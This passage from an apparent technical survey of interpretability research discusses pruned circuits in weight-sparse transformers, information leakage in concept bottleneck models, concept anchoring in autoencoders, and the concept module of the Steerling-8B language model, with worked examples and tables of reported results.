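3. The head copies the second neuron's output as the value. A positive value makes a closing double mark more likely, and a negative value a single one.

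The main parts of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 that the task uses. Only some of its nodes have the same meaning throughout the training text.

Gao and colleagues used a second circuit to predict errors in the model's output. The model determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far and testing whether the average is high enough. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and the complete, unpruned model did. It also mistook a flat list for a nested one when an earlier comment contained an unmatched bracket. These errors are good evidence of formation, because the researchers predicted them from the circuit and they occur on inputs unlike those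 used to find it.

The researchers understood only parts of the model. They chose three tasks because they looked simple, and spent about a day working through each by hand. The third circuit was only partly readable. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of equal ability, partly because current chips are built to multiply full blocks of numbers. Making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. A larger model improves this trade-off, but its circuits become hard to read beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still described both the computing demands and the limit on readable circuits as unsolved.

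### Circuits that pruning creates

A zero weight transmits no signal, so a weight-sparse model has no hidden connections of the kind that worried SoLU's designers, and its simple wiring is a real property of the model. But people interpret the pruned circuit, and pruning searches for any small set of nodes that does the task. The circuit they see can therefore still reflect selection, even if training has changed the model.

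Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, found that pruning can produce a small circuit even for a nonsensical task. He trained small sparse models on children's stories and confirmed that they usually had smaller circuits than a dense model. He then pruned them for a task in which the next word had to be "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 10 for the sensible version with "she" and "he". It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsensical task needed more nodes, but a model has no reason to contain a circuit for it at all.

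Pruning also changed what parts of the network did. In one circuit for pronouns, the attention head concentrated on the name in the complete model but spread its attention evenly over the sentence after pruning. In another circuit, a node did not distinguish questions from statements before pruning but represented questions afterward.

The clearest failure involved sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". If the two people always differ in gender, a circuit gets the same answers whether it matches the pronoun to the first name or chooses the gender opposite to the second name's. Drori therefore checked the circuits on sentences with two men or two women. The complete model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 there, so it wasn't relying on the second rule. Many of the pruned circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero, so although they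 were simple and readable, they explained the model incorrectly.

Drori blames the pruning, not the sparse training. He also set the discarded nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues froze them at their averages. He thinks using averages may be more faithful, but his circuits then needed about 100 nodes just to match a pronoun to a name. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter test, in which any two values with the same supposed meaning should be interchangeable.

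### One weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied single weights across ordinary text instead of pruning. They set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote short rules for where the weight mattered, such as "the token is *import* or *from*", and the researchers kept the best rule.

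To test a rule, they removed the weight, then restored it only on tokens where the rule held. Suppose removing the weight raises the model's loss by 0.0004. Restoring it where the rule holds must undo at least 0.0003 of this increase, and restoring it everywhere else must undo no more than 0.0001. The rule also has to exclude at least half of all tokens, since a rule that always held would pass trivially. The table shows the share of non-zero weights with a successful rule.

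| Model | On the text used to write the rule | Reliably, on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models make the fairest comparison, because they share a design and were trained on the same stories. On the original text, the dense model looks more than half as interpretable as the sparse one, but most of its rules fail on new text. Sparse training therefore seems to produce weights with simpler roles, and the dense model is a useful null model here.

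Even so, about 85 per cent of the non-zero weights in OpenAI's model have no reliable rule. Some of these weights may have roles that the rules could not express, since most rules refer only to a token and its neighbours. The rules also describe when a weight matters, but not what it contributes. None of these models is yet understood as a whole.

### Does a simple model explain an ordinary one?

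A complete account of a sparse model would not establish how ordinary, dense models work. Two networks can give the same answers by different methods, and sparse training rules out many methods that a dense network could use.

Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two by training a sparse model together with a set of bridges to an existing dense one. At each step, a bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. The training objective penalizes inaccurate translations. It also penalizes differences between the dense model's output and the output of hybrid runs, which start in one model and cross a bridge to finish in the other.

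They then changed one number in the sparse model, which records the type of quotation mark, from its "double" value to its "single" value. When they carried this change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar change, from a line of code that ends without a colon to one that ends with a colon, had a weaker effect. Training had not included edits to individual numbers, so these results were not guaranteed. They show that the dense model has a direction that controls the type of mark, but not that it finds the opening mark with one head and copies the type from one neuron. The researchers also chose both examples by hand and used models with four layers.

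The error on long lists is better evidence that the sparse and dense models share a method. Dense models of similar ability made the same error, although nobody had trained them to resemble the sparse one. They might fail on long lists for some other reason, but the sparse circuit did yield a testable prediction about them.

Another approach is to simplify an existing model. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) continued training GPT-2 and OLMo-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, to minimise the number of attention links between tokens while keeping the loss below a chosen limit. GPT-2 kept 0.22 per cent of its links, and its loss rose only from 3.48 to 3.50. OLMo kept 0.44 per cent, and its loss rose only from 2.25 to 2.29. On a letter-copying task, 9 attention heads accounted for 90 per cent of the sparse GPT-2's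 behaviour, compared with 61 heads in the original.

The 9 heads may not be the ones that mattered in GPT-2 before the extra training. Draye and colleagues measured the overlap on two other tasks and found that only 40 to 50 per cent of the most important heads were the same before and after. For individual links the overlap was 5 to 10 per cent, compared with 2 to 5 per cent expected by chance. They conclude that the extra training reorganised the computation, and they say that preserving the original circuits was never the goal. The two versions might still follow the same method with different heads, which a count of shared parts can't rule out. Even so, the result makes it unsafe to treat the sparse version as a simplified account of how the original worked.

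Dense models may also need less untangling than this work assumes. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the MLP neurons of ordinary language models already give descriptions as sparse as those from autoencoders. If so, researchers can trace some circuits in the original model without asking whether a substitute resembles it.

Sparse models can be useful even if ordinary ones work differently, because they give researchers known units on which to test their tools. *Sparse Transformer* trained a sparse autoencoder to copy the output of one layer of its model. The autoencoder's assumption of sparsity was true of that layer by construction, and its dictionary had as many units as the layer had neurons. Yet the closest match to each neuron's direction had an average similarity of only 0.47. A transcoder, which has a similar design but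 must reproduce the layer's computation by predicting its output from its input, reached 0.71.

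## Concept bottlenecks and information leakage

Developers of a concept bottleneck model name its concepts before training, whereas the units of a sparse model are named afterward by people who study what activates them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network with two parts. The first, g, turns an input x, such as an image, into scores for listed concepts, such as "bone spurs". The second, f, predicts an answer, such as how severe a patient's arthritis is, from those scores alone, so the prediction is f(g(x)).

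A doctor can read the scores, correct one that looks wrong and have f recompute the answer. Koh and colleagues found that such models made about as many errors on the final answer as ordinary networks. But a score can contain information beyond the concept it is named for. This leakage means that the design doesn't guarantee formation, even though it appears to.

### Two losses and three ways to train

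Training needs two labels for each input, a list c of the concepts that are really present and the right answer y. The concept loss, L_c, penalizes scores that disagree with c. The answer loss, L_y, penalizes wrong answers. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining them:

- **Independent training.** The first part minimises L_c(g(x), c). The second part separately learns to predict the answer from the true concepts, by minimising L_y(f(c), y).
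- **Sequential training.** The first part learns in the same way. The second then learns from the first part's scores instead of the true concepts, by minimising L_y(f(g(x)), y).
- **Joint training.** Both parts learn together, by minimising λ·L_c(g(x), c) + L_y(f(g(x)), y). If λ is zero, the concept labels have no influence and the result is an ordinary network.

Designers also choose what passes between the parts. A hard bottleneck passes only 0 or 1 for each concept. A soft one passes a probability, such as 0.91. A logit bottleneck passes the unbounded number that the network converts into that probability.

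### A tiger that scores 0.91

Suppose a model has to tell tigers from zebras, which are equally common, and its only concept is "striped". Both animals are striped, so a model that used only this concept would be right half the time. But suppose the first part of a soft bottleneck outputs 0.91 for every tiger and 0.99 for every zebra. Both scores are above 0.5, so both count as correct, and the concept accuracy is 100 per cent. The second part can then classify every animal correctly by answering "zebra" for scores above 0.95 and "tiger" for scores below it.

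Information theory measures the difference in bits. If two animals are equally likely, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which one it is. The true concept has the same value for both animals, so it gives 0 bits about which one it is, while the predicted score gives the full 1 bit.

Joint training favors this leakage. The usual concept loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. It averages 0.052 for scores of 0.91 and 0.99, compared with 0.010 if every animal scored 0.99, so the leak adds 0.042 to the concept loss. But it can eliminate the answer loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.693 that results from guessing. The leaking model therefore has the lower total loss for any λ below about 16. Raising λ further doesn't rule out leakage, because scores of 0.98 and 0.99 would carry the same bit while adding only about an eighth as much concept loss.

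The leak causes problems as soon as somebody uses the concepts. Suppose a zoologist looks at a picture of a tiger, agrees that the animal is striped and sets the score to 1. Because 1 is above 0.95, the model changes its answer from "tiger" to "zebra". With a hard bottleneck, the leak would show up in the concept accuracy, because the model could separate the two animals only by marking one of them "not striped".

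Two papers from 2021 established the problem. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues traced it to the additional information in soft scores, which makes the second part harder to interpret. The other paper is *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* by Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026), they mapped which parts of an image the concept scores depended on and found that an accurate score can also rely on features that don't belong to the concept.

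### Measuring the extra information

Concepts are supposed to be informative about the answer, so a measure of leakage has to subtract what the true concept would have revealed. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, do this with two measures. Let cᵢ be the true value of a concept and ĉᵢ its predicted score. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer, and the mutual information I(ĉᵢ; y) is how much of that uncertainty the score removes. Concept-task leakage is

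CTLᵢ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ; y)/H(y))

For the tigers and zebras, the difference is 1/1 − 0/1 = 1, the highest possible value. A negative difference would mean the model had learned the concept badly, so it counts as zero.

Inter-concept leakage measures whether two scores reveal more about each other than the true concepts do:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)·H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)·H(cⱼ)))

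Suppose we extend the example to equal numbers of tigers, zebras, lions and horses, and add a second concept, "hooves". Stripes don't help to predict hooves among these four animals, so the true concepts share 0 bits of information. Suppose also that the "striped" score is 0.91 for tigers, 0.99 for zebras and 0.05 for both unstriped animals, while the "hooves" score has one value for yes and another for no. The "striped" score then distinguishes tigers from zebras, which shows whether an animal has hooves for half of the animals, so the scores share 0.5 bits. Their entropies are 1.5 bits and 1 bit, so the leakage is 0.5/√(1.5 × 1) ≈ 0.41.

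Parisini and colleagues tested how well the measures predict the damage that leakage does to corrections. They set every concept to its true value and recorded how far the model's accuracy fell below that of a second part trained on true concepts. Across eight datasets, this shortfall correlated with concept-task leakage at 0.49 to 0.84. Inter-concept leakage was usually a somewhat weaker predictor. Hard, independently trained models scored close to zero on both measures, as expected.

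Raising λ reduced leakage but never removed it, and it helped less in logit models, whose scores can hold more extra information. Above a λ of about 10, training favored the concepts so heavily that the models often learned the final task badly. Parisini and colleagues also list two causes of leakage that λ does not address. The concept list may lack something the answer depends on, or the second part of the model may be too simple to compute the answer from the true concepts. In either case, extra information in the scores lowers the answer loss.

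### Leakage in four designs

Real datasets rarely come with a known rule linking concepts to answers, so it is hard to tell why a bottleneck fails on them. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, built artificial ones. In one, a model has to sort pictures of fictional robots into two types, "Glorps" and "Drents", by body parts that the researchers control. They compared four designs:

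- **The standard bottleneck** has a second part trained on the true concept labels.
- **The concept embedding model** gives each concept two learned lists of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent", and passes a mixture of the two.
- **The probabilistic model** represents each concept as a bell-shaped distribution over such lists.
- **The energy-based model** learns how well images, concepts and answers fit together. Until somebody corrects a concept, it predicts the answer directly from the image.

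The researchers also devised a test that changes a concept's score without changing the model's answer about the concept. They replaced scores with the model's own scores rounded to yes or no. If the second part of the model uses only the concepts, this should change nothing. The table shows both leakage measures and the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots whose concepts they replaced.

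| Design | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage | Change with the model's own answers | Change with true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| Concept embedding | 0.098 | 0.024 | −18.0 | +9.3 |
| Probabilistic | 0.108 | 0.041 | −17.7 | −6.7 |
| Energy-based | 0.002 | 0.000 | −6.0 | +3.5 |

The leakage figures come from a single training run, so small differences between them mean little. But they show why leakage measures should be paired with a test of whether the model uses the extra information. The standard model's scores contain some extra information, but rounding them did not hurt its performance, so its second part was not relying on that information. The concept embedding and probabilistic models did rely on the information that rounding removed.

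The energy-based model's near-zero leakage is the most misleading figure in the table. Its concept scores carry almost no extra information because the model doesn't derive its initial answer from them. A reader who took the displayed scores as the reasons for that answer would be mistaken.

Leakage did more damage when software supplied the concepts. In a label-free bottleneck, a language model writes the list of concepts, and CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches a picture, replaces human labellers. On robots, correcting such a bottleneck with true answers lowered its accuracy by 7.8 points. Replacing its scores with its own rounded answers lowered accuracy by the same amount, so the second part was using something other than the yes-or-no concepts.

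Skirzyński and colleagues found a similar pattern in photographs of 25 bird species. When they corrected every concept, the accuracy of a bottleneck trained on human labels rose from 39.6 to 70.6 per cent, while that of a label-free bottleneck fell from 84.8 to 44.5 per cent. These results come from one training run, and leakage may not explain the whole fall. Correcting a concept in the label-free model sets its score near the top or bottom of its usual range, so correcting every concept gives the second part of the model a set of extreme scores unlike anything in its training.

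### A loss that asks for too little

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that leakage follows from the training objective rather than from faults in particular models. The concept loss requires that the concept can be recovered from its unit, but it doesn't prevent the unit from encoding other information. In the worst case, a unit could encode the entire image and still satisfy the loss. In statistical terms, training makes the unit sufficient for the concept but doesn't make it minimal (free of all other information). Probes have the same limitation, since they can show that information is present but not that it is the only information there.

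Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds a loss so that the concept must also predict the unit's value. Each yes-or-no concept has two fixed target values, 3 if it is present and −3 if it is absent. The extra loss grows with the squared distance between the unit's value and its target, and a weight, γ, scales this loss. Training also adds random noise to each unit. In the tiger and zebra example, both animals would have a target of 3, so the loss would penalize any gap between their scores, and the noise would obscure a small gap.

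Almudévar and colleagues tested this on Shapes3D, a set of artificial pictures of simple objects. Each model had to name the object's shape, but the concept list left out the shape, the colours of the floor and walls, and the object's orientation. The last two columns show the share of uncertainty about the omitted properties that the units removed, beyond what the listed concepts reveal. All the bottleneck models predicted the listed concepts with 100 per cent accuracy.

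| Model | Accuracy on shape | Floor and wall colours | Orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 100.0% | 45.5% | 42.7% |
| Concept bottleneck | 100.0% | 18.1% | 20.6% |
| Minimal, low γ | 100.0% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Minimal, medium γ | 32.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Minimal, high γ | 30.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The ordinary bottleneck identified every shape correctly, although the concepts its units were labelled with hardly help to identify a shape. When the penalty was strong enough to limit the units to the information their labels describe, accuracy fell to about 30 per cent, so most of the original success must have come from leakage. With the lowest γ, the units lost nearly all their information about colours and orientation but still identified every shape. This suggests that a penalty can remove irrelevant information long before it removes information that helps with the task.

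The ordinary bottleneck kept a fifth of the information about orientation, even though orientation does not help in naming the shape. Some information therefore leaks because nothing in training removes it.

The remedy did much less on photographs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the highest γ reduced the information about omitted attributes only from 18.5 to 17.6 per cent, and accuracy fell from 73.8 to 70.5 per cent. On CUB, a set of bird photographs, the information fell from 3.8 to 2.4 per cent and accuracy from 77.6 to 73.5 per cent. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is still difficult for such varied images. They don't regard the lower accuracy as a failure, because a model limited to the listed concepts should do worse when the list is incomplete.

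### The case for keeping the leak

Espinosa Zarlenga draws a different conclusion from the same fact. Labelling concepts is expensive, and nobody can list in advance everything a task will depend on, so most real lists are incomplete. A model that cannot recognise reptiles because nobody listed "scales" is of little use, even if each of its units represents only the concept it is named for. He therefore proposes controlling where the extra information goes, without claiming that leakage is always harmless.

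He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The first is sufficiency. Let R be the part of the representation that a correction leaves alone. R should carry everything about the answer that the input contains and the listed concepts lack:

I(y; R | c) ≈ I(y; x | c)

The vertical bar means "once we know". The second condition, localisation, requires each listed concept to affect the answer only through the part that a correction changes. A user can then correct "striped" without erasing the information that distinguishes tigers from zebras.

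To encourage this, training adds the answer loss the model would have if someone corrected every concept. A model that distinguishes tigers from zebras only by scores of 0.91 and 0.99 does badly on this loss, because the correction sets both scores to 1. The loss pushes such information to where corrections don't change it. It encourages localisation only indirectly. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that networks tend to find simple solutions, and that using the corrected value where it appears is simpler than storing the concept a second time.

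He tested the idea on CUB's 200 bird species with only 22 concepts. An independently trained bottleneck identified 47.6 per cent of the birds. A hybrid model, with 500 unlabelled units beside the 22 named ones, identified 73.3 per cent. The two were almost equally good at predicting the concepts, and the hybrid also benefited from corrections. For each species, he compared the five units with the largest weights in each model. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, while two independently trained bottlenecks that differed only in their random seed shared 4.5. For a hybrid trained without the extra loss, the overlap was 2.0.

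This is good evidence that the hybrid uses the named concepts in much the same way as a model that has nothing else. It doesn't show how much of an answer those concepts account for. Hundreds of small weights on unlabelled units can add up to more than five large ones, and the hybrid was about 26 points more accurate than the model without those units. A user who sees only the named concepts may therefore get a correct explanation of only a small part of the answer.

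Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a bottleneck without leakage would give an equally partial account of the bird while being wrong more often. This is a fair reply if the aim is to identify birds, but it is less persuasive if the aim is to know what a decision was based on, because without leakage the answer depends only on the listed concepts.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as leakage. He counts the 500 unlabelled units as a leak, since information reaches the answer around the concepts. By the narrower definition, only a named unit can leak, so the unlabelled units are a remainder, whose size developers can report to users. Both sides could accept a design that Almudévar and colleagues themselves suggest, which adds a separate unit for useful information that the list omits, so that the named units can stay free of it.

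The robot experiment shows one limit of relying on information outside the concept list. The list named six foot shapes, but the test included four others, which appeared on 40 per cent of the robots. Even after the researchers corrected every listed concept, the standard bottleneck correctly classified only 77 per cent of the robots with unfamiliar feet, compared with 92 per cent of the rest. The other designs pass on information beyond the list and could in principle have made up for the gap, but none outperformed an ordinary network. In the concept embedding model, a probe trained on the unfamiliar feet could tell pointed from flat ones with 99 per cent accuracy, but probes trained on familiar feet were between 30 and 90 per cent accurate on the unfamiliar ones. The information had leaked through in a form that a second part trained on familiar feet could not use reliably. Espinosa Zarlenga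 accepts that leakage may cause problems when a model is given data unlike its training set.

### Training on shuffled labels

Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, used a null model to test whether a bottleneck's answers depend on what its concepts mean. He shuffled the concept labels among the training images, so that a picture of a ship might have the labels for a horse, and trained each model again. Shuffling didn't change how common each concept was or which concepts usually occurred together, but it removed all information in the labels about the picture or the right answer. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance.

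Park had a particular reason to check for leakage, because correcting one concept in his design changes the predictions for others. The model sorts inputs into learned profiles, which are typical combinations of concepts. If a user confirms that a person is wearing earrings, the model uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of a "dressed-up" profile, and therefore of a necklace. These links between concepts might have let information leak in a new way, even though the design passes only hard concepts to its second part.

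The table shows the results for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of picture. The list had 892 concepts.

| Model | Accuracy after training on shuffled concepts (chance is 1%) |
|---|---|
| Latent class bottleneck | 1.0% |
| Hard bottleneck | 1.0% |
| Stochastic bottleneck | 5.0% |
| Label-free bottleneck | 65.3% |

The stochastic model, which links concepts through a bell-shaped distribution over their logits, leaked slightly. The label-free model did as well as it had with the proper labels (64.8 per cent). According to Park, the model's second part reads information about the class from continuous concept values. Hundreds of such values, all computed from the picture, can identify its class whatever they are named. Tests on random networks showed the same problem in label scores for autoencoders.

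The test was somewhat unfair to the label-free model, because Park had to switch off the filter that normally discards concepts the model cannot predict well. That filter would have discarded every shuffled concept, so a developer following the usual steps would have noticed that something was wrong. The result still shows that the model's accuracy on the final task is no reason to trust its concepts.

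Park's other results suggest that preventing leakage can reduce accuracy only slightly when there are many concepts. With the proper labels, moving from a soft to a hard bottleneck lowered accuracy from 39.3 to 38.0 per cent on CIFAR-100, and from 67.5 to 67.3 per cent on CUB with 112 concepts. The latent class model also passes hard concepts, yet it reached 40.0 and 72.4 per cent, higher than the soft bottleneck on both datasets. The case for allowing leakage is therefore strongest when there are few concepts, and weaker when developers can get more labels or make better use of the ones they have.

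### What high concept accuracy shows

Developers most often cite concept accuracy as evidence that a bottleneck works. High accuracy shows that the listed concept can be recovered by checking whether its score is above or below a threshold. This is worth having, because a concept's name describes its score badly if the score is often wrong.

High concept accuracy doesn't show that the second part of the model uses the score as a yes-or-no concept. Parisini and colleagues trained two soft models on artificial pictures of shapes, one with a λ of 0.1 and the other with a λ of 0.01. Both predicted the concepts with 100 per cent accuracy. When given the true concepts, the model with a λ of 0.1 was no less accurate than a second part trained on them, while the model with a λ of 0.01 was 67 points less accurate. A user could not have told from the concept accuracies which model was safe to correct.

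Improvement under correction is better evidence, but it isn't conclusive either. Parisini and colleagues point out that a model can improve when people correct it and still leak information, and Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid was designed to do both. A unit can therefore pass this causal test without being semantically faithful.

Neither hard concepts nor shuffled labels show what a unit responds to. If every striped animal in the training pictures stands in tall grass, a unit for "striped" can be perfectly accurate by detecting grass. Rounding its score to 0 or 1 doesn't correct that mistake. Shuffling the labels doesn't reveal it, because shuffling breaks their link to the grass as well as to the stripes. Finding the mistake takes a test like the one Räz proposed for "airplane", with pictures such as a tiger on bare ground.

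Rounding is still a useful first check because it needs no new labels. A developer can replace each score with the model's own yes or no and see whether the answers change. In the tiger example, the answer would change to zebra. The same question arises for a language model with named units, such as Steerling-8B, which has a much longer list of concepts and predicts the next word.

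## Giving named concepts fixed places during training

Training a concept bottleneck requires labels for every listed concept. Developers can instead choose one important concept, assign it a place in the activations and let training determine the rest. They can also reserve places for tens of thousands of concepts in a language model. In both cases, a place named for one concept may end up representing other things as well.

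### A place for red

*Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (Fraser and Wielopolski, 2025) tried the smaller version on colours. Its autoencoder receives a colour as three numbers, for the amounts of red, green and blue. It turns them into an activation of four or five numbers and rebuilds the colour from that. Every activation is rescaled to length 1, so all activations lie on a sphere and the dot product of any two depends only on the angle between them.

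The training loss starts with the error in the rebuilt colour and adds terms that arrange the sphere:

- **Anchor.** For an example labelled "red" with activation z, the penalty is 1 − z·v, where v is the direction of the first axis, (1, 0, 0, 0). It is 0 if z lies exactly on that axis and 1 if z is at right angles to it.
- **Separation.** For each pair of activations in a batch, labelled or not, the penalty is (z·z′)¹⁰⁰. A similarity of 0.99 gives about 0.37 and one of 0.9 gives only 0.00003, so the term pushes apart activations that nearly coincide and ignores the rest.
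- **Repulsion.** A second version of the network adds penalties that push all activations off the first axis. One of them is the square of an activation's first number.

The researchers labelled only about 83 of 96,064 training examples as red and deliberately made the labels noisy. They trained 60 networks from different random seeds, and red ended up in the intended place in all 60.

The anchor fixes which direction represents red, which the rest of training leaves open. Rotating the whole sphere changes no dot product, so the separation term stays the same, and the second half of the network can learn to undo the rotation before it rebuilds the colour. The sceptical argument about dictionaries relies on the same freedom, but in that case the directions depend on the tool used to find them, while the anchor fixes red's direction in the network itself. People picked the first axis arbitrarily,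 but the trained network does represent red there, which makes this a case of formation.

### Deleting red and losing cyan

Fraser and Wielopolski then removed red in two ways. First, they suppressed it while the network was running by subtracting the part of each activation that pointed along the red direction. This leaves almost nothing of an activation for pure red, so they expected the network to output middle grey. The average squared error would then be (0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5²)/3 = 0.25, and the measured error was 0.28. For colours similar to red, such as orange, the error increased in proportion to the square of their similarity to red.

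To delete red permanently, they zeroed all the weights that write to or read from the first axis. The table shows how much each intervention raised the error.

| Colour | Suppression, anchor only | Deletion, anchor only | Deletion, anchor and repulsion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | +0.28 | +0.33 | +0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | +0.34 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Deleting the axis ruined cyan as thoroughly as red. Cyan is the opposite of red and apparently lay at the other end of the same axis. Plots in *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, the researchers' shorter account of the work, show that suppression cleared only the end near red, while deletion cleared both ends. The loss in this case did not keep other colours off the axis. Repulsion terms did, by clearing the axis early in training and then weakening so that the anchor could pull red into the empty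 space.

Giving a concept a fixed place therefore doesn't guarantee that the place holds only that concept. The anchor penalty applies only to examples of red, so having cyan on the same axis doesn't raise it. Almudévar and colleagues made the same point about bottlenecks, where training makes a unit sufficient for its concept but not minimal, meaning that the unit can also carry other information. A test can easily miss this problem. Somebody who had tried only suppression, one of the two interventions, on these seven colours would have concluded that the axis held only red and its close relatives.

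The table describes one network from each set of 60, picked by the researchers for its highly selective interventions. They scored selectivity by how closely the damage to each colour followed its similarity to red, with 1 as a perfect fit. Suppression averaged 0.95 across the 60 networks and varied little. Deletion with repulsion averaged 0.86 and varied much more, so repulsion does not reserve the axis equally well every time.

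This network also has nowhere else to keep red, since every colour must pass through the same four or five numbers. In a transformer, a second copy of a concept could bypass the anchored place through the residual stream, or arrive later by attention from an earlier word. Fraser and Wielopolski list this as an open problem and have not yet tried the method on transformers. Some critics worry that this kind of training teaches a model to hide its thoughts. The researchers reply that the loss never penalises representing red and only affects where the model does so. That is a reasonable answer about hiding, but a model might still keep a second copy because it was useful.

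### Thirty-three thousand names

Guide Labs worked at a larger scale with Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights. The company's release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), called it the first model that can trace any token it generates to concepts a person can understand. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes it as the largest publicly available language model of its kind. Steerling is a diffusion model that learns by filling in hidden tokens in its training text, and it writes new text in blocks of 64 tokens.

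Nobody had a list of concepts broad enough for a language model's training text, so Guide Labs built one, called Atlas, in four stages:

1. Another company's language model, Mistral Small 3.1, read 44 million short passages and tagged each with roughly 10 to 15 phrases of its own choosing. This produced 14 million different tags.
2. A clustering program sorted the tags into 80,000 groups. Mistral rated how well each group held together, and about 17,000 groups failed.
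3. Mistral named the remaining groups, and the company merged near-duplicates.
4. A smaller model learned to assign the resulting concepts to any passage, and it then labelled the whole training text.

The final list has 33,732 concepts, such as "Infant feeding nutrition" and "Fire behavior and resistance". About 80 of them describe tone.

So a language model supplied the vocabulary that is meant to be human. To check whether Mistral had given fluent names to meaningless groups, Guide Labs showed people the words most typical of 100 concepts. They recognised a concept in 55 per cent of their responses and found only noise in 17 per cent. In other sessions, people rated names for 34 of the concepts on a scale from 1 to 5. Mistral's names evidently suit the words, since they averaged 3.98, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 for the name of a similar but different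 concept.

The fit between labels and passages is less certain. Mistral rated the relevance of concepts to passages at 3.50 out of 5 when the concepts came directly from the tags, but at 2.94 when the smaller model assigned them to new passages. Steerling was trained on the smaller model's labels, so its "fire behavior" concept includes that model's mistakes.

### An exact split

Steerling's concept module sits between the last layer of the transformer and the output layer. It receives the final activation h and computes a strength between 0 and 1 for every labelled concept. Each concept has a learned direction, and the module adds up the directions, weighted by their strengths, to get a labelled part k. It does the same for 101,196 unlabelled concepts, which training is free to define, to get an unlabelled part u. Whatever is left over is the residual:

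ε = h − k − u

The output layer gives each possible token a score, which is the dot product of its input with that token's direction w. The score therefore splits into three parts:

score = k·w + u·w + ε·w

The first two parts split further into one contribution per concept. In the finished model, at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts contribute at each position, so a person can read the whole list.

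The split is exact, as Guide Labs stresses, but that is no evidence that the model uses the concepts. Adding the three parts gives k + u + (h − k − u) = h, as the company notes in an appendix, so in normal use the output layer receives the same activation as it would without the module. The sum would be just as exact if every concept had a random direction, because the residual would make up the difference. Changing one concept's strength does move the scores by the predicted amount, provided that the residual keeps its old value. If the module recalculated the residual after the change, the new residual would cancel the change.

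Any real dependence on the concepts has to come from training, which combines four losses:

- **The language loss** penalizes wrong guesses at the hidden tokens.
- **The concept loss** penalizes strengths that disagree with the labels. A label covers a whole passage, so the module first works out the probability that the concept appears anywhere in it. If the strengths at two tokens are 0.5 and 0.2 and the rest are zero, this is 1 − (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.6.
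- **The reconstruction loss** trains the unlabelled concepts to supply whatever the correct labels leave out of h.
- **The independence loss** penalizes linear correlation between the labelled part and the unlabelled part.

During training, the three parts often do not add up to h. The procedure randomly drops some of the residual to make the output layer rely more on the other parts. It also uses teacher forcing, which replaces the labelled part with one built from the correct labels. Guide Labs did this at every step at first, then gradually reduced it to half the time. Teacher forcing is meant to limit leakage, because a correct yes-or-no label cannot carry extra information.

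Teacher forcing had a clear effect in a trial on a smaller model, with about 1.5 billion weights. To check whether a concept's direction suits its name, Guide Labs lists the tokens whose scores the direction raises most and has Mistral rate from 1 to 5 how well they match the name. With teacher forcing half the time, the average rating reached about 3.7. When teacher forcing fell to zero, the average stalled near 2.6, although the two models were equally good at language tasks. The design and data were the same, so the labels must have shaped the directions the model learned, which is good evidence of formation.

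### What 0.876 counts

Guide Labs measured its own model, and its two headline results are a concept contribution of 0.876 and a label alignment of 3.77 out of 5. The concept contribution for a token is

(|k·w| + |u·w|) / (|k·w| + |u·w| + |ε·w|)

averaged over many predictions. It puts labelled and unlabelled concepts together. As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose the labelled part adds 0.5 to a score, the unlabelled part 8.26 and the residual 1.24. The contribution is 0.876, and it would be the same if the labelled part added 8.26 and the unlabelled part 0.5. Coverage, one of the company's own five conditions for a faithful explanation, concerns concepts that people can read, so the labelled share matters and the combined figure does not reveal it.

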